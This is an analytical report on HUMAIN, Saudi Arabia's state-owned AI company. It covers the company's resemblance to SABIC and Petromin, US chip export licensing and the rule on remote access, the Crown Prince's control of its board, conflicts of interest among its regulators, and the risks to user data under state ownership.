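Petromin was the kingdom's first national oil company. The government founded it in 1962, when the future King Faisal was prime minister, and expected it to replace Aramco, which then belonged to American oil companies. It went into steel, glass, fertiliser, shipping and refining. It was a state agency with no capital of its own, and the government approved its budget each year. Its governor kept tight personal control and hired many people who weren't qualified. In the 1960s it announced many projects that nobody heard of again. In 1975 its board approved a $13 billion, five-year programme based on the mistaken assumption that gas supplies were unlimited.

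Later that year Crown Prince Fahd took petrochemicals from Petromin and gave them to a new ministry under Ghazi al-Gosaibi, one of the young administrators Fahd had been promoting. In 1976 the ministry set up the Saudi Basic Industries Corporation (SABIC) as a proper company with $2.8 billion of capital and a small management team. Gosaibi's team dropped or renegotiated every project it inherited. A royal commission chaired by Fahd supplied land and infrastructure. SABIC turned cheap gas into chemicals for export and grew into a profitable multinational.

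In Jadaliyya's *Steffen Hertog, Princes, Brokers, and Bureaucrats*, Hertog calls organisations like SABIC "islands of efficiency". They recruited and rewarded staff separately from the rest of the state, and some had explicit permission to bypass it. The OECD's *State-Owned Enterprises in the Middle East and North Africa* (2013), which Hertog helped to write, compares airlines and argues that ownership matters less than managers' freedom to run the company, a clear commercial purpose, and supervision by a single powerful person or body.

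### Does HUMAIN meet the conditions?

HUMAIN resembles SABIC in several ways. A crown prince sponsors it, other parts of the state supply the land, and the plan is to turn cheap energy into something foreigners will buy. It is a company rather than a government agency, and it hired its chief executive from outside the civil service. The search for 211 plots is the kind of shortcut around the bureaucracy that Hertog describes.

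The ruler's backing is a less reliable advantage than it looks, because a powerful sponsor can get resources and keep rivals away for a bad project as well as a good one. Petromin also had protection at the top, from Faisal and his oil minister. Fahd, who did so much for SABIC, also adopted as his "pet project" a refinery at Rabigh that suffered repeated delays and cost overruns and didn't start production until 1990.

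HUMAIN's weakest point is its closeness to the ruler. Hertog says that the royal family is kept at arm's length from Aramco. At SABIC, Fahd chaired the commission that provided the land, while Gosaibi chaired the company. The Crown Prince chairs HUMAIN himself. Amin told Martin that he was not raising his construction targets for now, but added, "If I get asked by His Royal Highness to accelerate, I will absolutely accelerate." Insulation from ministries doesn't help much if the chairman can overrule the commercial plan.

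HUMAIN's purpose is only partly clear, and it is much broader than SABIC's was. The company is supposed to make money, but also to build Arabic models that reflect regional norms, attract chip designers, train Saudi engineers and support local startups. The OECD warns that state companies often have several such goals and no agreed way of trading them off.

Hertog also concluded that Saudi Arabia "could not have built up an Aramco-like organisation from scratch". Aramco's skills came from its American founders, and the state was careful not to disturb them. HUMAIN could draw on those skills for large construction projects, and Amin came to it from Aramco's technology arm. But it had no comparable Saudi institution from which to inherit the skills to train frontier models.

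Good Authority explains the success of SABIC and its peers differently, giving more credit to professional boards and competition. On this account, the best thing about HUMAIN may be that it sells to foreign companies that can go elsewhere if the service is bad, whatever the Crown Prince thinks of it.

### Soft budgets and big announcements

The main objection to the Saudi case is that state backing, which makes HUMAIN fast, could also make it careless. The Hungarian economist János Kornai called this problem a "soft budget constraint" in 1979. Managers who expect the state to cover their losses have less reason to avoid them. A state company may get more money even after building a data centre nobody wants, a mistake that could bankrupt a private company.

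Depending on one powerful sponsor can also reward managers for announcing huge plans, because they get the credit at once and any shortfall appears years later, perhaps under someone else. Petromin published its 1975 programme a week before the cabinet approved the national plan that the programme was supposed to fit into. Within three weeks of its launch, HUMAIN had announced $23 billion of deals and a target for its share of the world's model training.

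State ownership doesn't always lead to this. The OECD report contrasts two Gulf airlines. Kuwait Airways employed about 5,000 people to run 10 to 12 working aircraft and lost over $275 million in the 2010–11 financial year. Emirates, which the Dubai government fully owns, had made money consistently since 1985.

The PIF's own projects provide evidence on both sides. The Signal's *The state's return* (2026) lists five "giga-projects" backed by the fund: Neom, Roshn, Red Sea Global, Qiddiya and Diriyah. Neom is the best evidence for the objection. Its centrepiece, The Line, was to be a city 170 kilometres long, but in 2024 Bloomberg reported that officials expected to finish only 2.4 kilometres by 2030. The fund cut the value of its giga-projects by about 12% in its accounts for that year. Semafor's *Saudi's PIF hits $1 trillion in assets amid rising costs* (2025) describes falling profits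 and surging project costs across the fund. But Red Sea Global has opened hotels and Roshn has handed over homes, which are more ordinary products that the companies could deliver in stages.

Data centres are more like the hotels than The Line. Amin wants to build in standard blocks of 100 MW, and each block is useful even if the next is never built. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports that the two companies have begun the first 100 MW of the 1.5 GW planned at Oxagon. If demand disappoints, they can stop there and lose much less than they would on a half-finished city, so HUMAIN's mistakes should be cheaper than Neom's even if it is as prone to overpromising.

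HUMAIN's budget appears to be tightening. An adviser quoted by Hancock said the PIF had been "explicit" that its companies must draw less on state money. The joint venture with stc will build 250 MW first, and the rest depends on winning contracts. But some of the replacement money comes from the state too. Arab News' *PIF-backed Humain secures up to $1.2bn to expand AI infrastructure* describes a financing deal with Infra, the national infrastructure fund, which may be more lenient than a commercial bank.

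Amin says HUMAIN sells all its capacity before deploying it. As long as that is true, it is hard to tell whether its budget is soft, meaning that the state would cover its losses, because a company with more customers than it can serve has no losses to cover. We would learn more from a year in which orders fell short and the Crown Prince still wanted to build.

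## The American case for supplying HUMAIN, and the controls attached

Saudi ministries can supply HUMAIN with land and electricity, and the PIF can supply money, but the chips come mainly from American companies, which need US government permission to ship them to Saudi Arabia. Washington has granted some of that permission since November 2025, so it is helping to build up a company that another state owns.

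### Why American officials support the sales

The US government justifies the exports mostly as a way to keep other countries using American technology. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced approval of chip exports to HUMAIN and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and said the approvals would promote "continued American AI dominance". The department also promised to keep supporting exports of the "American AI technology stack", meaning the chips, cloud services and models that AI products run on.

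*U.S. AI Statecraft*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes what the United States hopes to gain from the Saudi and Emirati deals. The deals tie Gulf infrastructure to American suppliers in a region where Chinese suppliers have made inroads, open a market for chips and cloud services, and bring Gulf money into American AI companies. They might also let American officials build security and governance standards into data centres that become a model for other countries.

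Mohammed Soliman made a more ambitious case in the Middle East Institute's January 2026 memo. He called the competition with China a "compute marathon", in which more computing power produces more capable AI, and argued that the United States must therefore add capacity abroad as well as at home. American cloud companies could serve Asia and Africa from Gulf sites that Washington had approved. He conceded that the first approval was modest, but valued it as a precedent because it created a legal route for much larger sales. He thought the rest of the Gulf, East Africa and South Asia could follow the same route.

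Soliman's argument about total computing depends on whether American companies are short of electricity or chips. If they lack electricity, a data centre in Riyadh lets them run chips that would otherwise sit idle, and total computing rises. If chips are scarce, each one Nvidia sends to Riyadh is one that a customer in Texas doesn't get, so the sale only moves computing abroad. Amin, who is selling access to energy, says energy is the limit.

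Who uses the machines also matters. The National reported that an American customer would use most of the capacity in HUMAIN's 84 MW Nvidia plan, which fits Soliman's argument well. Capacity that HUMAIN keeps for Saudi ministries is still an American export, but it is harder to count as American computing.

American officials also argue that China would fill the gap if the United States refused to sell. CSET points to Huawei's cloud service in Saudi Arabia, and to an early 2025 estimate that Huawei's Ascend 910C chip had 60% of the inference performance of Nvidia's H100, from the generation before Blackwell. A Chinese supplier was therefore a possible but inferior choice. The better China's chips are, the riskier it is for the United States to refuse a sale, and the less it can ask for in return.

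The chips for HUMAIN look like one part of a wider bargain, so AI policy probably doesn't explain the whole decision to supply them. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership* (2025) lists an AI memorandum among many other agreements from the Crown Prince's visit that November. Saudi Arabia raised its promised investment in the United States from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion and agreed to buy nearly 300 tanks. President Trump approved future deliveries of F-35 fighters. It's hard to say what HUMAIN would have received without the other agreements.

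### Why a sale to Riyadh needs a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, runs American export controls on chips. Its rules define advanced AI chips largely by their performance and apply wherever the chips are. BIS controls Nvidia's chips even though most are made in Taiwan, because the factories there use American technology. The rules also cover later transfers, so HUMAIN may need permission to pass a chip to another company inside Saudi Arabia.

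Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the chip, the destination country, and the user, including where the user's ultimate parent company is located. The list of countries has changed several times.

BIS first restricted advanced chips in October 2022, mainly targeting China. Hogan Lovells' *US intensifies export control restrictions on semiconductor and supercomputing activities* explains that a year later BIS extended the controls to more countries where it saw security risks or a risk of diversion, in which an approved buyer passes chips to a forbidden one. BIS used its existing country groups for this, including D:4, which it maintains because of concerns about missile technology and which included both Saudi Arabia and the UAE.

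In January 2025, just before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers for chip licensing and put new controls on the weights of some AI models. The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, the same day HUMAIN announced its partnerships with Nvidia and AMD. Saudi Arabia still could not buy chips freely.

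It couldn't. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) describes what BIS continued to enforce after that date:

- It required licences for advanced chips going to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, apart from some that also belonged to a favoured group.
- It required licences for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau, wherever the chips were going. D:5 contains the countries under an American arms embargo, including China.

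HUMAIN had escaped the Diffusion Rule's worldwide system, but the older requirement still applied to it. In November 2026 BIS formally removed the rule and restored the earlier requirements for the three D groups, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS also extended them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. Saudi Arabia did not need to be added because D:4 already covered it.

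### The approval of November 2025

HUMAIN waited six months for its first known approval. In *Firmer Details Emerge on U.S.-Gulf AI Cooperation*, published by AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, Robert Mogielnicki mentions China's role in the region and resistance inside the US government as explanations for the delay.

The Commerce Department announced the approval on 19 November 2025, during the Crown Prince's visit to Washington. HUMAIN and G42 could each buy chips with computing power equivalent to 35,000 GB300s, then Nvidia's most advanced product, according to Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025). Because the limit is on computing power, HUMAIN can use its allotment on another maker's chips, and would presumably get more of them if each was less powerful.

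The approval covered 5.8% of the 600,000 chips HUMAIN has said it would buy. The approved chips would draw only about 70 MW, so filling the 3 GW target would take about 43 approvals of the same size.

Mogielnicki asked whether the two governments had privately agreed on a longer schedule of exports, or whether the Americans had kept the allotment small to preserve their leverage. The public evidence doesn't settle this. As of early December 2026, no larger approval for HUMAIN appears to have become public, but the company has behaved as if it expects more chips.

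Some controlled chips have arrived. At the end of August 2026, TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that systems using AMD's MI355X chips were running in Saudi Arabia and serving customers. At 2 kW per chip, the 84 MW Nvidia plan would need about 42,000 chips, which is more than the whole allotment. This comparison is rough because newer chips may draw more power and the American customer may have its own licence.

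Amin told Martin in September 2026 that HUMAIN had access to all the chips its plans required. "I don't see any obstacles", he said. He was preparing a share listing, which gave him good reason to sound confident. He may also know of an export schedule that neither government has published.

### Conditions that nobody outside can read

The approval depends on HUMAIN meeting "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the Commerce Department has not published. When the department announced the approval, it said BIS was still "engaging with" the companies about the requirements, so some details may have been unsettled. BIS was to monitor compliance from then on.

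Soliman supports the sales but criticised this vagueness. He wanted public standards for the physical security of sites, for cybersecurity, and for keeping technology from restricted countries, so that chipmakers and data centre operators could invest with more certainty. He also asked for a fixed timetable between approval and delivery, because better competing chips may be available by the time a delayed chip is running.

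The secrecy also prevents outsiders from knowing whether HUMAIN is complying, or what BIS would do if it didn't. "Rigorous" could mean anything from a form that HUMAIN fills in twice a year to permanent inspectors and automatic reports on every large customer.

A second agreement, the US-Saudi Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership, adds little that anyone can check. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the Saudi foreign minister, Prince Faisal bin Farhan, signed it on the day of the chip approval. The State Department's summary, in MLex's *US signs strategic partnership on AI with Saudi Arabia* (2025), lists "the supply of advanced semiconductors", AI applications, infrastructure, national capabilities and investment. The Saudi account, in Arab News' *Saudi Arabia and US sign ‘Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership’* (2025), adds that the partners intend to use the kingdom's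 land, energy and location to serve demand at home, in the region and worldwide.

Neither summary gives a number of chips, a delivery date or a penalty. On the public evidence, the partnership is closer to a statement of intent than to the promise of supply that Amin takes it to be, and BIS seems free to refuse the next licence.

### Chinese labs and Chinese models

Amin has disclosed the most specific publicly known condition. He told Martin that, under the deal with the US government, HUMAIN will not let Chinese frontier labs train models on its machines. It may still offer its customers Chinese open-weight models. He said the Americans accepted this because "we are only providing inferencing".

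Separating the two is sensible because a Chinese lab that trained on HUMAIN's chips would gain a better model, which it could use for any purpose. If HUMAIN downloads a model the lab has already published, the lab gains users and some prestige but no computing power for its next model. The United States also could not withdraw the published weights by keeping them off Saudi machines.

But the arrangement fits poorly with the aim of spreading the whole American stack, since a Saudi office that uses a Chinese model on Nvidia chips has adopted only part of it. CSET warns that projects without good governance and continuing American leverage could end up "technically American, but strategically unaligned". HUMAIN has since commissioned humain-m3 from the Chinese developer MiniMax. The limit, as Amin describes it, would not stop HUMAIN from using a model that a Chinese lab had trained elsewhere.

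Some of these controls now overlap with a published rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, exactly a year after HUMAIN's approval. The rule deals with Chinese companies that can't buy advanced chips but can rent them over the internet from a data centre abroad. A seller now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that gives such companies a "significant volume" of computing. The rule also covers companies from the other embargoed countries and Macau.

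Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s or a few hundred Blackwell chips. HUMAIN would reach it by renting out roughly 1% of its allotment. BIS counts linked data centres together, so HUMAIN couldn't avoid the limit by spreading a Chinese customer's computing across several of them.

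Unlike Amin's distinction, the new rule covers running models as well as training them, and it depends on who the customer is. HUMAIN can run a Chinese open-weight model for a Saudi bank without reaching the threshold, however many chips the bank uses. If it rented the same chips to the model's Chinese developer, even just to answer that developer's users, it could need a licence. It is unclear which of these Amin meant by "only providing inferencing". The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products or posts for an online shop or social network, so HUMAIN could still do some business with Chinese companies either way.

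BIS also applied the rule to chips it had already allowed out of the country. If HUMAIN bought chips for Saudi customers and later took on a large Chinese customer, it would have to apply for a licence. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. BIS says it may impose import restrictions, stricter chip licensing or a lower export status on countries that tolerate evasion. Because the Saudi government owns HUMAIN, it would have trouble arguing that it hadn't known about evasion there.

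### What the UAE has and Saudi Arabia lacks

HUMAIN and G42 received the same allotment in November 2025, but their positions have since diverged. On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE from group D:4 to A:5, which is mostly close American allies. As Soliman told Hancock in September, Saudi Arabia did not yet have that status, and it appears not to have received it by early December.

The UAE's upgrade exempts only particular buyers from the licence requirement for AI chips, which BIS kept for everyone else. Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, can now buy advanced chips without a licence. So can eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, and their subsidiaries in the UAE. G42 and its affiliate Core42 are exempt only until 6 April 2027. If they haven't become American companies by then, they must apply again to keep the exemption.

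| | HUMAIN and Saudi Arabia | G42 and the UAE |
|---|---|---|
| **Approval in November 2025** | Equivalent of 35,000 GB300s | Equivalent of 35,000 GB300s |
| **Country status in September 2026** | Not in A:5 | In A:5 since July |
| **National AI company** | Needs licences | Exempt until 6 April 2027 |
| **Government agencies** | No published exemption | Exempt |
| **State-owned companies in general** | No published exemption | Not covered by the agencies' exemption |
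| **Published pressure to change owner** | None | Become American or apply again |

The exclusion of state-owned companies matters most for HUMAIN. If Saudi Arabia received the same terms as the UAE, a Saudi ministry could buy chips without a licence, but state ownership alone would not qualify HUMAIN to do the same, and BIS would have to add the company to a list by name. Under the Emirati rule, the Commerce Secretary decides such requests within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. BIS says it will consider the applicant's compliance record and ability to follow the rules.

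According to Hancock, G42's executives have held early talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Soliman thinks HUMAIN has a similar plan, and said that bringing in outside investors is "how the Humain team gets ready for a G42 ...". That is an analyst's interpretation, and the expense of data centres would also explain why HUMAIN is looking for investors. Aramco's purchase of 49% of HUMAIN in November 2026 did not add American ownership, since both shareholders answer to the Saudi state.

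BIS justified the Emirati upgrade by citing the UAE's military cooperation, its investments in the United States, its own export control system and the BIS officer stationed there. Saudi Arabia can offer much of the same. It became a major non-NATO ally during the November 2025 visit and has promised investment on a similar scale. A Saudi upgrade wouldn't be surprising, but the terms given to G42 suggest it could come with demands about who owns HUMAIN.

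### Diversion, favours and distance

American lawmakers disagree about these deals. The House Republican Policy Committee has presented the Saudi agreements, including the AI memorandum, favourably. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, attacked the UAE upgrade and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about its risks to national security.

One controversy concerned MGX, an investment firm backed by the Emirati state. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that BIS promised to "favorably review" applications involving the firm, and that MGX had used a digital currency from a company with ties to the Trump family for a $2 billion investment. This complaint is about the UAE and isn't evidence of favouritism towards HUMAIN. But officials find it difficult to answer suspicions of favouritism when they approve buyers one at a time, on conditions they don't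 publish.

Security objections usually begin with the risk that chips will be diverted to China. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, shows how this might happen. Naharnet's *Trump administration to block China from indirect access to American AI technology* (2026) reported suspicions that it had also diverted Nvidia chips into China. A few days later, Arab News' *US to blacklist Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal, source says* (2026) reported that the United States was about to put the company on its trade blacklist, amid allegations that its controlling shareholder was a Chinese spy.

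HUMAIN's defenders can reasonably reply that it is a very different kind of buyer, because it plans a modest number of large sites, its owner has a great deal to lose, and an inspector can count the racks. These points address smuggling well, but they are less reassuring about remote access, where the chips never move and the inspector has to find out who is behind a customer's account. BIS now expects data centres to investigate their customers' indirect owners too, and HUMAIN's ability to do that has not been tested publicly.

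The US government also complicated its own argument about China by approving sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to Chinese buyers in six months, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). That is about 26 times HUMAIN's known allotment, although the chips may be much less powerful than GB300s. The Pentagon lists all four Chinese companies highlighted in the underlying committee report as allegedly military-backed. If Chinese companies can buy so many chips directly, leaks from Saudi Arabia would add proportionally less to what they have, though that is unlikely to reassure anyone who thinks the direct sales are a mistake.

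The location of the machines is a worry even if no Chinese company gains access to them. Once American companies depend on computing in the Gulf, a host government could threaten to interrupt it, and an enemy could attack it, as happened to AI infrastructure elsewhere in the Gulf during the war with Iran. BIS says the UAE's new access will not compromise the building of data centres in the United States, and American officials can also point to Saudi investment there.

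The objection about location is weak at 70 MW, since losing one or two data centres would only be a nuisance. It would be much stronger at 3 GW, especially if most of the customers were American. The precedent that Soliman welcomes should therefore concern a sceptic, because each later approval may seem like a small addition to the one before.

### How much control the licensor has

The US government owns no shares in HUMAIN, but it has some of the residual control that Grossman and Hart associated with ownership. The clearest example is the remote-access rule, in which BIS put a new limit on whom a data centre could serve after some of the chips had already been sold. Owning HUMAIN gave the PIF no vote on the rule.

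BIS's power is mainly to withhold chips and restrict customers. It doesn't appoint HUMAIN's managers, set its budget or decide what political content its Arabic models may produce. The chips already in Riyadh would probably keep working after a dispute, at least until they broke down or became obsolete. The Crown Prince therefore has much more control over what HUMAIN does today than over how large it can become.

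Control over growth matters a great deal, though, for a company with HUMAIN's plans. HUMAIN needs further permission for nearly all the chips required to reach 3 GW, and it would still need permission after reaching that target. If chips last five years, a 3 GW company has to replace about 300,000 a year, more than eight times the November 2025 allotment.

HUMAIN pays for a building before the chips arrive, which strengthens the Americans' position. At the $11.5 million per megawatt assumed earlier, a 100 MW building costs $1.15 billion without chips. If the US government asks for a new condition after the building is finished, HUMAIN must accept it or leave the building empty. HUMAIN can limit that risk by building in stages or by signing American customers, who have their own reasons to want the licence approved.

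Saudi Arabia has some leverage in this negotiation because it can slow its investments in the United States or turn to Huawei. Turning to Huawei would probably end HUMAIN's American supply, so that threat is most useful if the Saudis never have to carry it out.

Most other countries that founded their own AI companies could expect to depend on a foreign government for chip licences, as HUMAIN does, because they would also have to import the chips. A US government that took over an American lab would not have this problem. The terms offered to G42 suggest that the licensing government can also influence who owns the company. If BIS made HUMAIN the same offer, the PIF would have to choose between keeping its majority stake and getting chips without a licence.

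## The case against an AI company chaired by the ruler

American licences limit which chips HUMAIN can buy and which Chinese customers it can serve. They do little for the Saudi citizens who use its services, and they give the US government no say over its board. Critics of the PIF argue that state ownership in Saudi Arabia means control by one man, the Crown Prince, whom hardly anyone can overrule. They made this argument about the fund before HUMAIN existed, and it applies well to who controls HUMAIN, but less well to what the company does with its users' data.

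### One chairman at every level

Suppose HUMAIN's managers wanted to build a very large data centre before they had customers for it. They would take the plan to the board, then to the PIF if they needed more money, and perhaps to the economic council that supervises the fund. The Crown Prince chairs all three and leads the cabinet as prime minister. King Salman, his father, renewed that cabinet in August 2026 and kept every minister in place, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia reconstitutes Cabinet under Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman* (2026).

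The fullest account of this concentration of power is Human Rights Watch's *The Man Who Bought The World*, a 95-page report on the PIF from November 2024. It notes that as prime minister the Crown Prince can appoint every member of the fund's board. According to the report, he wanted the fund to buy particular stocks in early 2020, when share prices were collapsing at the start of the pandemic. The board voted against the purchase because it seemed too risky. He then went to the King, who issued a royal decree that allowed the fund "to avoid existing PIF governance rules and follow the opinion of the Chairman".

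Yasir Al-Rumayyan, the fund's governor, said this in a documentary for a Saudi government-backed broadcaster. He had no obvious reason to invent a story that makes the fund's rules look weak, so his account is unusually good evidence. It also shows that directors were willing to vote against the Crown Prince at least once, though their vote didn't bind him. Al-Rumayyan now sits on the board of HUMAIN, which the Crown Prince also chairs and where he could presumably get around a vote in the same way.

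Concentrating power helped end the old lack of coordination between Saudi agencies, but critics complain that the Crown Prince replaced it with a system that depends on his own judgement.

### Who sits on the board

In October 2025 HUMAIN listed eleven people on its board besides the Crown Prince:

| Background | Directors |
|---|---|
| **Ministers** | Abdullah Alswaha (communications and information technology), Faisal Alibrahim (economy and planning) |
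| **Royal court advisers** | Fahad Toonsi (also the board's secretary general), Mohammed Al-Tuwaijri |
| **PIF executives** | Yasir Al-Rumayyan (governor), Yazeed Alhumied and Turqi Alnowaiser (deputy governors), Abdullah Alabduljabbar (head of Sanabil Investments, a PIF company) |
| **Data and AI authority** | Abdullah Alghamdi (president) |
| **Aramco** | Amin Nasser (chief executive) |
| **Outside technologist** | Raghu Raghuram (former chief executive of the American software company VMware) |

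Eleven of the twelve board members, including the chairman, held posts in the Saudi state or in companies it controls. Raghuram could ask hard technical questions, but he couldn't outvote the rest of the board. The others would risk their main jobs if they opposed the chairman, who leads the government and the fund that employ most of them.

It isn't clear whether the board changed after Aramco bought its 49%. The two shareholders said that both would oversee HUMAIN's growth plans, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *"أرامكو" تكمل الاستحواذ على 49% من "هيوماين" بضخ 9.9 مليار ريال* (2026). Aramco's chief executive had a board seat a year before Aramco owned any shares. An investor with 49% would normally ask for more seats and a veto over the largest decisions. If Aramco has a veto, it could modestly restrain spending, because Aramco has its own accounts and answers to outside shareholders. But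 the state also controls Aramco, and the veto wouldn't stop a decision that the Crown Prince and Aramco's managers both wanted.

### What the data and AI authority can do

Alghamdi's seat on the board looks like a plain conflict of interest, because he heads the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA). How serious it is depends on what powers SDAIA has over a company like HUMAIN.

Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority, SDAIA, which the King established by royal order in August 2019, has a broad mandate. It reports directly to the prime minister and is the only body responsible for national data, according to Saudipedia's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA)* (2025). According to the law firm Gowling WLG, Cabinet Resolution 292 made it the country's main authority for regulating, developing and overseeing AI.

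SDAIA's binding powers are narrower. The kingdom has no law specific to AI and has announced no plan to pass one, according to *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, a guide by another law firm, CMS. SDAIA publishes many guidelines on AI, but they don't bind anyone unless another law gives them force. It enforces mainly through the Personal Data Protection Law, which controls how organisations collect, use and transfer personal data. Alsubaie's *Saudi Arabia's data protection authority steps up enforcement* reports that SDAIA's committees issued 48 decisions in a year against organisations that had broken the data protection rules. HUMAIN Chat handles whatever its users type, including personal details, so the law very probably covers it.

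SDAIA may soon have more power over AI itself. In April 2026 it consulted on a draft Responsible AI Policy that would make private developers register, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority opened consultation*. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia’s New Digital Economy* (2026), an overview by an advisory firm, adds that the policy would sort AI systems by risk and require audits. The draft covers both government bodies and private companies, but it isn't clear whether a state-owned company would count as private for registration. If it didn't, HUMAIN would have fewer duties than its private competitors.

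For now, the conflict is mostly about personal data. It would extend to AI safety if the draft took effect and SDAIA had to audit HUMAIN's models.

### The regulator's seat

If a user complained to SDAIA that HUMAIN Chat had passed on private conversations, Alghamdi would be responsible for enforcing the law against a company whose interests he is supposed to look after as a director. A finding against HUMAIN would be embarrassing for a business he helps to run, perhaps just as it was trying to sell shares.

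SDAIA has other reasons to want HUMAIN to do well. Its research centre started the ALLaM models that HUMAIN took over. According to DGA Group, the national strategy that guides SDAIA's work also aims to attract around $20 billion of investment in data and AI by 2030 and to put Saudi Arabia among the top 15 AI nations. With those targets, SDAIA would probably find it awkward to punish the country's best-known AI company even if SDAIA's president had no seat on the company's board.

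Keeping Alghamdi out of the decision, the usual remedy for a conflict of interest, wouldn't achieve much here. His colleagues would still be judging a company chaired by the Crown Prince, who also chairs their own organization, SDAIA. Alghamdi thanked the Crown Prince in that role in a statement that the Saudi newspaper Okaz published in 2026.

The same problem arises with data centres. The Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST) regulates cloud computing and data centres, which make up most of HUMAIN's business. CST's *Our Board Members* lists its chairman as Alswaha, the communications minister, who also sits on HUMAIN's board. If a private Saudi cloud company complained to CST about HUMAIN, a HUMAIN director would chair the body handling the complaint.

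Cybersecurity regulation is more separate from HUMAIN. The National Cybersecurity Authority's *Members of the Board* lists Musaed Al-Aiban, a minister of state who was not on HUMAIN's 2025 list, as chairman. But the board also includes the heads of State Security and General Intelligence, so it is not independent of the security services.

The conflict of interest comes from who holds the seats, even if no one has done HUMAIN a favour. The arrangement does have some merit, since Saudi Arabia has few senior people who understand AI, and a board without Alghamdi would know less about the models it inherited. SDAIA could keep most of that benefit by sending a non-voting observer who has no part in enforcement. As things stand, a clean report on HUMAIN from SDAIA or CST shouldn't reassure a foreign customer very much.

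### Human Rights Watch on the fund

Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that the PIF had "facilitated and benefited from human rights abuses". Three sets of findings support this.

Critics question how the fund acquired some of its companies. In 2017 Saudi authorities detained many businesspeople and members of the royal family in what they called an anti-corruption campaign. Internal Saudi documents from a Canadian court case indicate that an adviser to the Crown Prince ordered Al-Rumayyan to transfer 20 companies from that campaign into the fund. Human Rights Watch says the state may have taken them from their owners without due process. One of the companies, Sky Prime Aviation, owned the two planes that Saudi agents took to Istanbul in 2018, where they murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. A US intelligence report released in 2021 concluded that the Crown Prince had approved the murder,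 which he denies. The fund's ownership of the planes doesn't show that its managers knew what the flights were for.

Land clearance is more directly relevant to a company that builds. Saudi authorities forcibly evicted members of the Huwaitat tribe from the area planned for Neom, which a PIF company is developing. They arrested people who protested and killed one of them. Courts later sentenced three residents to death and two to 50 years in prison for resisting. HUMAIN's Oxagon site is part of Neom, though it is unclear whether anyone lived on that plot.

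Finally, the fund tried to keep information from foreign investigators. A US Senate subcommittee examining Saudi influence in the United States had subpoenaed four American consulting firms that worked for the PIF. In November 2023 the fund sued the firms in a Saudi court to stop them handing over information. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who led the inquiry, said this effectively threatened the firms' employees with up to 20 years in prison if they complied with the subpoenas. American officials rely on information from HUMAIN and its suppliers to enforce the conditions on its chips. If the fund did the same in a dispute about HUMAIN, an American partner with staff in Riyadh might have to choose between obeying a US subpoena and obeying a Saudi court order.

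Human Rights Watch wrote to the PIF with its general conclusions in August 2024 and had received no reply by 11 November, shortly before publication. It has not been able to do research freely in Saudi Arabia since 2006, so it relied on laws, court documents, company records, press investigations and telephone interviews. The findings based on court documents or on statements by the fund's own governor are harder to dismiss than the report's broader judgements about the Crown Prince's motives.

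The report came out six months before HUMAIN's launch, so it has no findings about the company. It urges businesses to investigate human rights risks before dealing with the PIF or its subsidiaries, which now include HUMAIN, and to refuse contract terms that stop them criticising the Saudi government. The golf organisation PGA accepted such a term in its 2023 agreement with the fund's LIV Golf tour.

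### User data and speech

Anyone who runs a chatbot can usually read what people type into it, including questions about their health, their debts and sometimes their politics. The company that runs HUMAIN Chat belongs to a state that has arrested people for peaceful criticism.

Starting in September 2017, Saudi authorities detained dozens of clerics, academics and activists, according to Human Rights Watch. One was Essam al-Zamil, an economist who had questioned the revenue officials expected from selling shares in Aramco. Prosecutors accused him of belonging to the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement.

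Security agencies also have a formal role in the bodies that regulate data. When the King appointed SDAIA's first board in 2019, he included the interior minister, the intelligence chief and the head of State Security, according to Ajel's *New Saudi center for artificial intelligence and national data management*. State Security also has a seat at CST. These seats show that the services have a say in policy, but not that they have access to a company's records.

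The claim that a Saudi agency reads HUMAIN Chat conversations, or has asked to, is an inference from this record. The worry is reasonable, and a careful user might avoid political questions because of it. But the documented facts concern the state and its regulators, and they don't establish what HUMAIN stores, how long it keeps it or who it shares it with. Testing the company's models could show whether they avoid certain subjects, but not who reads the logs.

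State ownership may also add less to this risk than it first appears. Saudi authorities could put heavy pressure on any company with staff and servers in Riyadh. A private Saudi company might object a little more, or insist on a written order, which would leave a clearer record. HUMAIN differs more from a foreign company that keeps its data abroad, because Saudi agencies would have to ask another government for help in getting that data.

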